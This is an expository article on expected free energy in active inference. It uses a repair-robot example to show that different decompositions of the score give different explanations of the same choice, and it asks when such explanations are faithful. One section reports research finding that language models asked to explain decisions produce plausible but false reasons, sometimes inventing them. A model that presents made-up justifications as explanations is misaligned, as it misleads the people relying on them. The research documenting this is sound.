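# Expected free energy decompositions as explanations of an agent's action choices

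## How an active inference agent scores its options

Active inference is a framework for modelling how an agent perceives its world and acts in it. It grew out of theoretical neuroscience, mainly through the work of Karl Friston and his collaborators at University College London, and researchers now use it to build robots and software agents as well as to model people and animals. The agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and perceives by inferring the state of the world from what its sensors register. To act, it compares possible courses of action by a single number, the expected free energy (G), where lower is better.

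People who work with active inference agents usually write expected free energy (G) as the sum of a part that concerns the agent's goals and a part that concerns what it could learn. These parts can be read as the agent's reasons. For example, it went to the kitchen because it wanted food, or it switched on the light because it could not see. Whether that reading is right depends on much besides the formula.

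### States, beliefs and preferences

*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an agent near a heat source to distinguish what an agent senses from what it has to infer. The sensation of warmth is an observation, or outcome. The temperature of the source is a hidden state because the agent has no direct access to it. The agent instead has a belief, which here means a probability distribution over the possible states. Da Costa and colleagues distinguish this from belief in the everyday sense.

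The agent's beliefs come from its generative model, which describes how hidden states change and produce observations. In the simplest case, the model specifies how probable each state is at the outset, how probable it is that one state follows another under a given action, and how probable each observation is in each state. A decision problem with this structure is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). When an observation arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule, or an approximation that takes less computation, and its belief shifts towards the states that made the observation likely. The agent also uses the model to predict what it would observe if it took some action.

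In *Active inference and learning*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016) distinguish the generative model from the "generative process", which is whatever in the world produces the observations. The two need not match. The model usually has far fewer states than the environment, as van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) note in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*.

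In active inference, a policy is a candidate sequence of future actions, whereas in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, it is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. To avoid confusion, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) call a fixed sequence a "plan" in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, but most of the active inference literature uses "policy".

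Active inference also represents an agent's goals as probabilities. The agent has preferences instead of the reward used in reinforcement learning. These preferences are a distribution over outcomes that gives desired outcomes high probability. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) treats the preferred probability of an outcome as proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the logarithm of that probability equals the reward plus a constant.

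Friston and colleagues describe preferences as the outcomes that an agent expects to encounter. On this view, the agent predicts that it will get the outcomes it prefers, then acts to make the prediction come true. This wording has caused some confusion. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the literature often uses the same symbol for the preferences and for the probability of observations under the generative model, although the preferences usually stay fixed while the probability changes with new evidence. The two can also differ, as when an agent is certain that it is about to see a blank dial but would prefer to see something else.

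### A repair robot

A repair robot is working on a machine with one fault, in either part A or part B. The location of the fault is the hidden state, and the robot assigns each part a probability of 0.5. In the first of two steps, the robot can read a gauge or wait, and in the second it repairs one of the parts. The gauge always shows which part is faulty. If the robot waits, it sees a blank.

The problem is a simplified version of the T-maze, a standard test in the active inference literature that van Oostrum and colleagues work through in detail. In the T-maze, a reward lies in either the left or the right arm, a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which one, and an agent that enters an arm cannot leave it.

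The robot's preferences cover five outcomes. The right-hand column gives the surprise of each in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of an outcome's probability and measures how improbable the outcome is.

| Outcome | Preferred probability | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge says A | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Gauge says B | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| Blank | 0.15 | 1.897 |
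| Machine working | 0.55 | 0.598 |
| Machine broken | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The robot's purpose is to get a working machine, and its preferences favor that outcome. They rank a gauge reading no higher than a broken machine and slightly below a blank.

The score uses three more quantities from information theory. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprise of outcomes drawn from it. It is zero when one outcome is certain and 0.693 nats (the logarithm of 2) for a fair coin. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of one distribution from another is the average extra surprise from expecting the second when outcomes follow the first, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The mutual information between two quantities is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other, on average.

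### The formula and the robot's two scores

For a single step, with preferences over outcomes, the expected free energy of a policy π is

G(π) = E[−ln C(o)] − H[Q(o|π)] + E[H[P(o|s)]]

Here o is an outcome and s is a hidden state. C(o) is the preferred probability of the outcome, Q(o|π) is the probability the model predicts for it under policy π, and P(o|s) is its probability when the state is s. H is entropy, and E is an average over the model's predictions.

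The first quantity is the expected surprise under the preferences, which is low when the policy leads to outcomes the agent wants. The second is the entropy of the predicted outcomes. It is subtracted, so a policy with more varied possible outcomes gets a lower, better score. The third is the entropy those outcomes would still have if the agent knew the hidden state, which is the noise in the observation itself. Papers seldom print the formula in this three-part form, but it follows in one line from Wei (2024), *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, where the expected information gain is the second quantity minus the third. For policies several steps long, the usual practice is to score each step separately and add the scores.

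If the agent reads the gauge, the model predicts "A" and "B" with probability 0.5 each. Both have a preferred probability of 0.10, so the expected surprise is 2.303 nats. The entropy of the prediction is 0.693 nats. The fault's location determines the reading, so the third quantity is zero. The score is 2.303 − 0.693 = 1.609 nats, calculated from the unrounded figures.

Waiting is certain to produce a blank. Both entropies are zero, so the score equals the expected surprise, 1.897 nats. Reading scores better by 0.288 nats. These scores cover only the first step and leave out the repair that follows.

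| First step | Expected surprise | Entropy of predicted outcomes | Entropy once the state is known | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the perfect gauge | 2.303 | 0.693 | 0 | 1.609 |
| Wait | 1.897 | 0 | 0 | 1.897 |
| Read a gauge that is right 80% of the time | 2.303 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 2.110 |

On expected surprise alone, waiting would score better by 0.405 nats. Including the 0.693 nats of entropy in the gauge's predicted readings reverses the ranking.

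In the third row, the gauge errs one time in five. It still reads "A" or "B" with equal probability, so the first two figures do not change. But the remaining quantity, the entropy of the reading when the location of the fault is known, is now 0.500 nats. This raises the score to 2.110, which is worse than waiting. The gauge breaks even with waiting when it is right just under 92% of the time.

The scale of the preferences matters as much as their order. In setting it, the designer of an active inference agent also sets, perhaps without realising it, how much entropy counts relative to the preferences. Doubling every reward behind the robot's preferences would not change the choices of an agent that simply maximises expected reward. Here it squares each preferred probability (before rescaling them to sum to one), which doubles the blank's advantage over a gauge reading from 0.405 to 0.811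 nats. The entropies stay the same, so waiting now scores 0.118 nats better than reading the perfect gauge.

### Grouping the terms

The three quantities are commonly grouped in two ways. One keeps the expected surprise separate and combines the two entropies. The negative of the expected surprise is the policy's pragmatic value, which is the expected log probability of outcomes under the agent's preferences. The entropy of the predicted outcomes minus the entropy that remains once the state is known is the mutual information between state and outcome. Active inference calls this the epistemic value, the information about hidden states that the agent expects to gain from its observations. G is the negative of the sum of the pragmatic and epistemic values.

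The other grouping subtracts the entropy of the predicted outcomes from the expected surprise. The difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, known as risk. The remaining term, ambiguity, is the entropy of the outcomes once the state is known, and G is risk plus ambiguity. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that the two expressions for G are equal, though each expression suggests a different reason for the same act.

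The names of these terms vary more between papers than the algebra does. Pragmatic value is also called extrinsic value, instrumental value or utility, and epistemic value is also called intrinsic value, information gain or salience. Papers also define *risk* differently. *BRAIN* (2026), a design for agents that share out capacity in mobile networks, uses the word for the expected surprise alone. Nuijten and colleagues attach preferences to hidden states and measure risk as the divergence between predicted and preferred states. Defining risk over states can change the total expected free energy as well as the label. Da Costa and colleagues show that risk over states equals risk over outcomes plus a further divergence, which they take to be close to zero. The robot's preferences concern outcomes, so its risk is defined over outcomes too.

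Even a large term has no effect on a choice if it is equal for every option. In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Corva (2026) considers an agent on a line that can stay where it is or move two units away, while a noisy sensor registers its position. If the noise is the same everywhere, both actions have the same epistemic value, so only the agent's preferences affect the choice. If the noise grows with distance from the starting point, staying provides about 0.55 nats of information and moving about 0.17. The objective and preferences are the same in both cases. Corva credits the general result to Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, who proved that in linear models with fixed Gaussian noise, the information-seeking terms are constant for every policy and every planning horizon.

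So far the robot has known exactly how its gauge works. An agent that is still learning its model can also gain information about the model's fixed parameters, such as the reliability of a sensor. The expected amount of this information is called novelty, and it lowers G, as epistemic value does. *Planning and navigation as active inference* lists novelty as a separate term from the information about hidden states and the extrinsic value.

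Suppose the robot has a gauge that is equally likely to be perfect or entirely random. The reading has an entropy of 0.562 nats given the location of the fault. If the robot also knew which sort of gauge it had, the average entropy would be 0.347 nats. Novelty is the difference, which is 0.216 nats when calculated from the unrounded values. Reading this gauge scores 2.172 without the novelty term and 1.956 with it, which is still a little worse than waiting.

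That calculation follows *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), which computes ambiguity with the state known and the parameters averaged out. Nuijten and colleagues compute it with both known, and also subtract novelty. If the robot used their version of ambiguity and kept everything else the same, the doubtful gauge would score 1.740 and reading would score better than waiting. The two versions agree whenever the parameters are certain, as they are for the perfect gauge, but they can lead an agent that is still learning to choose different actions.

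Friston and colleagues add a third kind of information gain, about which of several candidate models has the right structure. They use it to simulate an agent that must discover the rule behind correct choices in a puzzle with three coloured balls.

### Where the score came from

In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) described the expected free energy of a policy and divided it into extrinsic and epistemic value. They proposed it as a solution to the old problem of how an agent should divide its effort between exploring and exploiting what it already knows. In their account, the agent seeks information until there is no more to gain, then pursues its goals.

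The robot behaves this way with its original rewards. Once the gauge has identified the faulty part, a second reading is fully predictable and scores 2.303, so the robot waits instead, which has a lower score of 1.897. But an agent does not always gather information first. With doubled rewards, the robot waits from the start, even though it could still collect all the information.

Expected free energy (G) takes its name from variational free energy, which measures how badly a model fits the observations an agent has already made. Variational free energy is part of the free energy principle, which *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) compares to the principle of least action in physics. The free energy principle is a general description of how persisting things behave, from which one can build specific models. The usual argument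 for G is that an agent that minimises free energy now must plan by minimising the free energy it expects later.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute that step. They extend variational free energy to future observations in what they consider the most natural way, and the result discourages the agent from seeking information. G equals that quantity minus the expected information gain. If they are right, the information gain term in G does not follow from free energy minimisation alone. Champion and colleagues later found a root definition that yields all four formulas for G in use, but it has no known justification and restricts the preferences an agent may have over observations.

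None of this affects how an agent uses expected free energy (G). The agent is more likely to choose policies with low G, but the rule that turns scores into actions also uses other quantities.

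## What is claimed for the split, and what would make it a faithful explanation

Every quantity in the repair robot's score has a name, and an engineer can print it while the robot runs. An engineer can also print a neural network's internal values, but usually nobody decided in advance what each one should represent. Several researchers conclude from this difference that active inference agents are explainable by design.

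### The claims

In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023), Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues hold that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", at least at one level, because anyone can look up what the agent believed. The states are labelled, so an auditor can see that the repair robot gave part A a probability of 0.5 before it read the gauge and 0 or 1 afterwards. Albarracin and colleagues have in mind auditors who already know how such models work. For everyone else, they propose a further layer that describes the agent's state in ordinary language.

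Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, extend the argument from beliefs to actions. They start from the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that a person's beliefs and desires explain an action because they cause it. They argue that an observer can trace these causes step by step in an active inference agent, which updates its beliefs, computes G using its preferences, selects a policy and acts. They call this sequence the "agentic action chain". They attribute odd actions to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, and rule out the decision mechanism as a cause because it always optimises G.

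This list helps an engineer know where to look. If the repair robot never reads its gauge, it may be underestimating the gauge's accuracy, or its designer may have given a blank too high a preferred probability. But Wilson and colleagues assume that the decision mechanism is not at fault. A program that approximates G poorly, or picks its actions partly at random, can act strangely even when nothing is wrong with its preferences or model. The paper's worked example calculates an agent's empowerment in a T-maze, the degree to which its choice of action controls what it observes next. Empowerment is 1 bit at the start, 0 once the agent is stuck in an arm and about 1.6 bits after it has visited the cue. The example does not test whether anyone could use the chain to explain an action correctly.

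The broadest claim comes from Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. They write that all behaviour under active inference is explainable as a mixture of exploration and exploitation, and that any difference in behaviour comes from a difference in the agent's model of the world. They derive this from an assumption about physics. An agent is "precise", in their terms, if the full course of events outside it fixes everything it observes and does. For a precise agent,

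−log P(a | h) = E[log P(s | a, h) − log P(s, o | h)]

Here h is the agent's history so far, a is a future course of action, s is the course of external events, and o is what the agent observes. E averages over the events and observations that could accompany the action. The right-hand side is a form of expected free energy in which P(s, o | h) replaces the preferences.

The equation follows almost directly from the definition. If external events determine what the agent does, then the probability of those events given an action is their overall probability divided by the probability of the action. Subtracting the logarithms leaves only the term for the action's probability, which is the left side of the equation.

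It therefore holds for any precise agent, whatever happens inside it. The "preferences" are the probabilities of what actually happens to the agent, so a commuter who gets stuck at the same junction every morning counts as preferring the delay. Da Costa and colleagues state that they do not consider the agent's own representations, and that other kinds of agent can behave in exactly the same way. Their derivation supports a description of behaviour, and it describes a mechanism only when someone builds an agent that calculates these quantities and acts on them, as Da Costa and colleagues also do in simulation.

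### Putting the agent's state into words

The extra layer that Albarracin and colleagues propose combines a hierarchical generative model with a "self-report interface". The model's lowest level selects actions, the middle level treats the lowest level's beliefs as data and models attention, and the top level represents where attention is directed. The interface, for which they suggest a large language model, would turn the agent's internal states and decisions into sentences, as if the agent were talking to itself. They report no experiments with this design.

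Language models are themselves black boxes. A language model that explains an agent's choice plays no part in making that choice, and it has learned from human writing what reasons usually sound like. It can therefore give a plausible but wrong explanation even when it receives the correct values from the decomposition.

The repair robot read its gauge because the expected information outweighed its slight preference for a blank. If asked why the robot did this, a language model might well answer that it wanted to find out which part to repair. Most people would accept that explanation, even though the robot's score left out the repair.

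Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, provide evidence of how often language models make mistakes of this kind. They trained conventional classifiers to predict outcomes such as bad credit risk or failing a year of school. From each of four datasets, they selected 100 people for whom the prediction led to an unfavourable decision. For each person they computed SHAP values, which assign every input a share of the prediction. They then asked five language models for a short explanation, and supplied the correct answer by giving them the three largest values, along with an account of what such values mean and the person's details.

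The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, described the direction of a feature's influence correctly 98.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. In 86% of the errors, a model presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the employment data, for example, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Some models also invented reasons when none of the three values supported the decision, and told students who had never failed a class that they had struggled in the past. Accuracy broadly rose with price, so newer models may make fewer of these errors.

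Automatic checking reduces the number of unfaithful explanations. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) began with 100 explanations of the same general type, deliberately taken from the worst of four runs, of which 31 misstated a value, a direction or an order of importance. A language model then extracted each statement from the text, a simple program compared it with the table of SHAP values, and a language model rewrote the explanation where the two disagreed. With the best design, repeated revision left only 3 unfaithful explanations. The procedure does not check whether the table is faithful to the classifier.

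An active inference agent could supply its own table of the terms of G for every policy, but a language model can only report the terms it is given. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested three language models that never saw an agent's expected free energy. The models justified most of a small sample of actions for which the agent's own planner had scored an opposite action better, although the prompt encouraged this by asking why the agent had chosen as it did.

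### Faithful and plausible

Machine learning researchers already have terms for what goes wrong in these reports. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between a plausible explanation, which convinces people, and a faithful one, which accurately represents the reasoning that produced the output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that did not produce the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

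So neither asking people whether an explanation is good nor measuring whether it helps them can establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

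Faithfulness is hard to measure in language models because researchers cannot directly observe the decision process. They rely on indirect measures, whose results can vary across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the problem as open. With an active inference agent like the one in the robot example, researchers have the agent's calculation and can compare the explanation with it.

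### Built in or added afterwards

The strongest argument for the split is that it is part of the agent's own calculation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which gives information about a decision after the fact and may leave the mechanism obscure. One of his examples of post hoc explanation is a reinforcement learning agent with a second model that describes the agent's strategy in words. The second model learns to imitate human players' explanations, so its output may sound right without describing how the agent decides.

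Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using inherently interpretable models when the stakes are high. She shows that a post hoc explanation can match a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model made them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record alone. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so an explanation model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. A defendant given that explanation would believe race was the reason, although the original model never used it. Rudin prefers to call such an account a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

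The split of G looks much more like Rudin's interpretable models, at least in a small agent. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each of its parts has an intuitive meaning. The repair robot is both. An agent with four actions that looks ten steps ahead has 1,048,576 possible plans, too many to work through by hand. The terms of G may keep their meaning in such an agent, but the reader has to trust software to pick out the ones that mattered.

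Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it. Researchers once regarded attention weights, which a neural network uses to combine parts of its input, as a built-in explanation of its output, but later experiments cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to apply the same tests to built-in explanations as to post hoc ones. They also expect that no method will be perfectly faithful everywhere, so they recommend asking how faithful it is for a given model, task or range of inputs.

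### Why this and not that

An explanation can be faithful and still fail to answer the question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they do not mention the alternative, which Miller calls the foil.

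Rudin gives an example of an explanation that lacks this contrast. A saliency map marks the parts of an image on which a classifier's output depends. For one photograph of a dog, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looked almost the same. They showed which parts of the image the network used, but not why it should choose one label over the other.

The split of G does better because the agent scores its alternatives with the same terms, so one can subtract them. If the foil is waiting, the robot read the perfect gauge because it expected 0.693 nats more information, which outweighed a loss of 0.405 nats in pragmatic value. If the foil is the gauge that is right 80% of the time, the pragmatic values cancel and the whole difference is 0.500 nats of information. The explanation of the same act thus depends on the foil, so a report that gives only the terms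 for the chosen policy is incomplete.

However, numbers like these will not satisfy most people. Miller also found that people usually select one or two causes from many, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Someone has to turn "0.693 nats of epistemic value" into "the gauge would show which part was faulty", and a language model doing this may put in a better-sounding reason.

### Four tests

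These distinctions lead to four questions that one can ask about any term in the split:

1. The computation test: was the term computed in making the choice?
2. The change test: would changing it have changed the choice?
3. The label test: does its label tell a reader what it measures?
4. The truth test: is what it says true of the world?

The computation test separates a built-in explanation from a post hoc one. Albarracin and colleagues' argument is strongest on this test, since access to an agent's calculation is enough to settle it. A display of the terms, such as the one in a controller for mobile networks, can help an operator apply the test. A person, an animal or a neural network that someone merely describes in terms of expected free energy may fail the test, or nobody may know whether it passes.

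A term can pass the computation test and fail the change test. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure, in which researchers remove the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes. Researchers can do the same with the terms of G. Deleting the epistemic value from the robot's original calculation would make it wait, so the information made the difference. With doubled rewards, the robot computes the same epistemic value but waits with or without it. Raising that value by more than 0.118 nats, however, would make the robot read the gauge. A tester therefore has to specify the size and direction of the change, as well as the foil.

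The label test concerns what a reader will take a term to mean. Lipton points out that when a linear model predicts flu, its weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. A reader who sees only the word "vaccination" could misinterpret a correctly reported weight. The robot's pragmatic value can be misread in a similar way. It measures only the robot's preference for a blank over a gauge reading, but because it is higher for waiting than for reading, waiting can sound like the more practical way to get the machine repaired. Labels on hidden states need the same scrutiny. Wilson and colleagues note that explanation is easier when each state variable stands for one meaningful feature of the environment. A designer can arrange this by hand, but a model that learns its own states may not learn such variables.

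The truth test requires more than faithfulness, since a faithful account of a mistaken agent should include the mistake. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and people easily confuse the two. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. It had learned a real pattern in the records, which arose because those patients received more aggressive treatment. "The model lowered the risk because of the asthma" would be a faithful explanation, but a doctor who took it to mean that asthmatic patients needed less care could do them serious harm.

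The same can happen to the robot if the gauge is stuck on "A" but the robot still models it as perfectly accurate. The robot then computes the same epistemic value as before and reads the gauge because of it. An engineer who understands the label will correctly conclude that the robot expected to learn where the fault was. But the reading contains no information about the fault, and an engineer who trusts it will replace part A even when part B is broken.

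## The same score split two ways gives two different reasons

The repair robot scores reading the perfect gauge 0.288 nats better than waiting. An engineer has to divide that advantage into named parts to explain it, and the two usual divisions give different explanations of the same action.

### One entropy, two places

Let X, H and N stand for the three quantities in G: the expected surprise, the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and the entropy that remains once the state is known. Then G = X − H + N, and the two splits differ only in their brackets:

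G = X − (H − N)

G = (X − H) + N

In the first line, X is the pragmatic value with its sign reversed, and H − N is the epistemic value. In the second, X − H is the risk and N is the ambiguity. The two lines differ only in the placement of H, which is part of the expected information gain in the first and part of the match between predictions and preferences in the second.

The table shows both splits for three comparisons. A positive figure favours the first option named. All figures are in nats and come from unrounded values.

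| Comparison | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect gauge or waiting | −0.405 | +0.693 | +0.288 | 0 | +0.288 |
| 80% gauge or waiting | −0.405 | +0.193 | +0.288 | −0.500 | −0.213 |
| Perfect gauge or 80% gauge | 0 | +0.500 | 0 | +0.500 | +0.500 |

Under the first split, the robot's preferences counted against reading the perfect gauge, but the information outweighed the loss of pragmatic value, so the robot read the gauge to learn. Under the second, ambiguity is zero for both options and risk is 1.609 for reading and 1.897 for waiting, so the robot read the gauge only because the predicted outcomes were closer to its preferences.

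The second row has the same reversal. Under one split, the robot declines the 80% gauge because the information is worth too little to make up for losing the blank. Under the other, it declines because the gauge is too noisy, even though the gauge matches its preferences better. In the third row the explanations match because both gauges produce equally varied readings. H is therefore the same for each, and it makes no difference which bracket contains it. For any two options, the splits differ by exactly the difference in H between the options.

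The phrase "closer to its preferences" could mislead, because the robot prefers a blank to either reading. Risk compares the whole distribution of expected outcomes with the whole distribution of preferred ones. The robot expects the readings "A" and "B" in equal proportion and prefers them in equal proportion, so its risk is the surprise of their combined preferred probability, which is 1.609 for a probability of 0.20. A blank has a preferred probability of 0.15. A lamp that lit up regardless of which part was faulty, with a preferred probability of 0.20, would also have a risk of 1.609, although the robot could learn nothing from it.

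Wei describes the second split as distribution matching rather than reward maximisation, and notes that such an agent also seeks varied outcomes. On that view, some of the behaviour classed as curiosity under the first split is the agent trying to reproduce a preferred spread of outcomes.

The choice of split also affects how important a sensor appears. In Corva's example of an agent on a line, staying put offers 0.38 nats more information than moving away. In the other split, staying has 0.80 nats less ambiguity. The 0.42-nat difference is counted in the risk term, because the agent expects a narrower range of readings if it stays. An engineer could therefore correctly say that the better sensor was worth either 0.38 or 0.80 nats.

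If the noise is constant, ambiguity is the same for every policy and cannot explain any choice. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) derives this for JEPA world models, which are neural networks that make predictions in a representation they have learned. Only risk can then differ between policies in the second split. Policies might still differ in information in the first split, but according to the same paper no current JEPA world model computes that quantity. An explanation that such a model acted to learn would therefore fail the computation test.

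### Information inside the risk term

Risk can itself be split, and one of its parts is the information gain. For each possible state, take the divergence of the outcomes it would produce from the preferred outcomes, then average over the states. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) shows that this average is the expected surprise minus the ambiguity, or X − N. Subtracting the information gain, H − N, leaves X − H, which is the risk. In full,

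risk = E[D(P(o|s) ‖ C(o))] − information gain

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and E averages over the predicted states. For the perfect gauge, this gives 2.303 − 0.693 = 1.609. Someone who has just heard that the robot read the gauge to bring its outcomes closer to its preferences could therefore hear, with equal accuracy, that the lower risk came from information.

Millidge and colleagues propose an expression of this form as an alternative to G. They start from the idea that an agent should make the future it predicts resemble the future it prefers, and measure the divergence between the two over states and outcomes together. They call this the free energy of the expected future. It equals an expected divergence minus the information gain, and is less than G by exactly the ambiguity. When the agent's inference is exact and its preferences concern outcomes, as the robot's do,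 this objective equals risk.

The robot is a counterexample to Millidge and colleagues' conclusion that agents using this objective will explore in the same way as agents using G. They reason that the information term is identical in both. For the 80% gauge, the expected divergence is 1.802 and the information gain is 0.193, so the score is 1.609. A gauge that shows "A" or "B" at random has a divergence of 1.609 and no information gain, so it gets the same score, as does a perfect gauge. Waiting scores 1.897, which is worse, so a robot using this objective would read a random gauge as readily as a perfect one. Under G, the random gauge scores 2.303 and the robot waits.

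This happens because the expected divergence falls as the gauge becomes noisier, by exactly as much as the information gain shrinks. Millidge and colleagues mention that their objective also favours noisy observations, which they regard as a second exploratory term. In this example it cancels the information gain. A term can therefore explain a choice under one objective but have no effect under another that also contains it.

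### Why information gain is in the score at all

The first split looks more natural if curiosity follows from minimising free energy into the future, which Millidge and colleagues dispute.

Variational free energy compares the belief an agent holds after an observation with its generative model. It is also an upper bound on surprise, so an agent that lowers it is pushing down a ceiling on its surprise. Millidge and colleagues require any extension to future observations to keep both properties. The result is what they call the free energy of the future:

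F = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P*(o, s)]

G = E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P*(o, s)]

Here P* is the generative model biased towards the agent's preferences, and E averages over the states and outcomes predicted under the policy. The formulas differ only in that F contains the belief about the state after the observation, Q(s|o), and G contains the belief before it, Q(s|π). The average difference between the logarithms of these two beliefs is the information gain, so G equals F minus the information gain.

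The change also reverses the bound. With exact inference, G is lower than the expected surprise by the amount of information gained, so an agent can lower G by gaining more information without making its outcomes less surprising. Millidge and colleagues object only to the claim that free energy minimisation requires G, not to its use.

For the robot, whose inference is exact, F is just the expected surprise, so the robot waits.

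Whether such a robot avoids information or simply ignores it also depends on how F is split. Millidge and colleagues write F as an extrinsic term plus the information gain, and conclude that it discourages exploration. This split gives 1.609 + 0.693 for reading and 1.897 + 0 for waiting, so the robot seems to wait in order to avoid learning. But if a blank had the same preferred probability as each reading, 0.10, both options would score 2.303 and the robot would have no preference between them, even though reading offers 0.693 nats of information and waiting offers none. The robot would avoid information as such only if its designer fixed the extrinsic term separately.

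*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) extends the argument to a wider class of methods. "Evidence objectives" reward an agent for reaching outcomes that have a high preferred probability, while "divergence objectives" reward it for matching the preferred distribution. Information gain appears naturally in divergence objectives but not in evidence objectives. The robot that is indifferent between a blank and a reading shows that *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) goes too far in saying that agents with evidence objectives try to reach their goals "while learning as little as possible". The objective can seem to penalize information because expected surprise equals risk plus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, but a change in one term can offset a change in the other.

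More recent work supports the conclusion that someone has to add the information term. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, constructs a proper variational free energy for a planning agent and finds that the entropies cancel, leaving only the expected surprise and a term for each policy's prior probability. Kouw restores curiosity by requiring the agent's observations to provide, on average, at least as much information as the entropy of its preferences. Solving the constrained problem gives the information gain a weight. At a weight of 1 the agent behaves exactly as it would under G, and at 0 it has no drive to learn. In a T-maze with the weight set to 1, its policy probabilities matched those of an agent using G throughout 200 trials, to within the computer's precision.

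The program now multiplies the information gain by a separate weight, which gives the first split a role it does not have in plain G. The robot reads the perfect gauge if the weight is above 0.585 and waits if it is below. An engineer could change the robot's behaviour by adjusting only its curiosity, which is a good reason to describe the robot in terms of curiosity. Nothing in the calculation of plain G favours either split, and at least one published rule for choosing actions mixes terms from both.

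### Four formulas and two totals

Up to this point the splits have at least shared a total. That is no longer guaranteed when preferences concern hidden states. Champion and colleagues examine four formulas that the literature uses for expected free energy:

1. minus the information gain, minus the pragmatic value;
2. risk over outcomes plus ambiguity;
3. risk over states plus ambiguity;
4. the expected surprise of states and outcomes together under the preferences, minus the entropy of the predicted states.

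Champion and colleagues look for one definition from which all four formulas follow. If formula 2 is the definition, formula 1 equals it exactly. Formulas 3 and 4 equal each other, but they are only upper bounds on formulas 1 and 2. Starting from formula 3 instead gives formula 4 but not the other two. Formula 3 has a published derivation, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. They know of no comparable derivation for formula 2, even though it is the only starting point that leads to all four.

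Their proofs also hold only if the agent's sensors could produce the preferred outcome probabilities. Suppose the world is in state A or B, a sensor reports the correct state 60% of the time, and a designer wants the agent to see "A" with probability 0.8. Even if the world were always in state A, the sensor would show "A" only 60% of the time. Solving for the preferred state probabilities gives 2 for A and −1 for B, which are not valid probabilities. With this sensor, the preferred probability of seeing "A" must be between 0.4 and 0.6. A designer can choose any preferences over outcomes if each state always produces its own distinct outcome.

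In their preprint, Champion and colleagues presented this as a general limit on what an agent can prefer. Their 2026 version in *Neural Computation* applies the limit only to agents that need preferences over both states and outcomes. An agent with only one kind of preference can still plan well, but its terms may not translate into those of an agent with the other kind.

The totals can differ because an agent may prefer one state to another without being able to tell them apart. Suppose the robot's state includes both where the fault is and whether the robot is reading or waiting. A blank has a preferred probability of 0.15, which the designer must divide between waiting with a fault in A and waiting with a fault in B. If each gets 0.075, risk over states equals risk over outcomes and all four formulas agree. If the designer assigns 0.135 to A and 0.015 to B, the preferences over outcomes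 stay the same, because both states produce a blank. But the robot believes the two faults are equally likely, which no longer matches how its preferences are divided between the two states, so the risk over states for waiting rises from 1.897 to 2.408.

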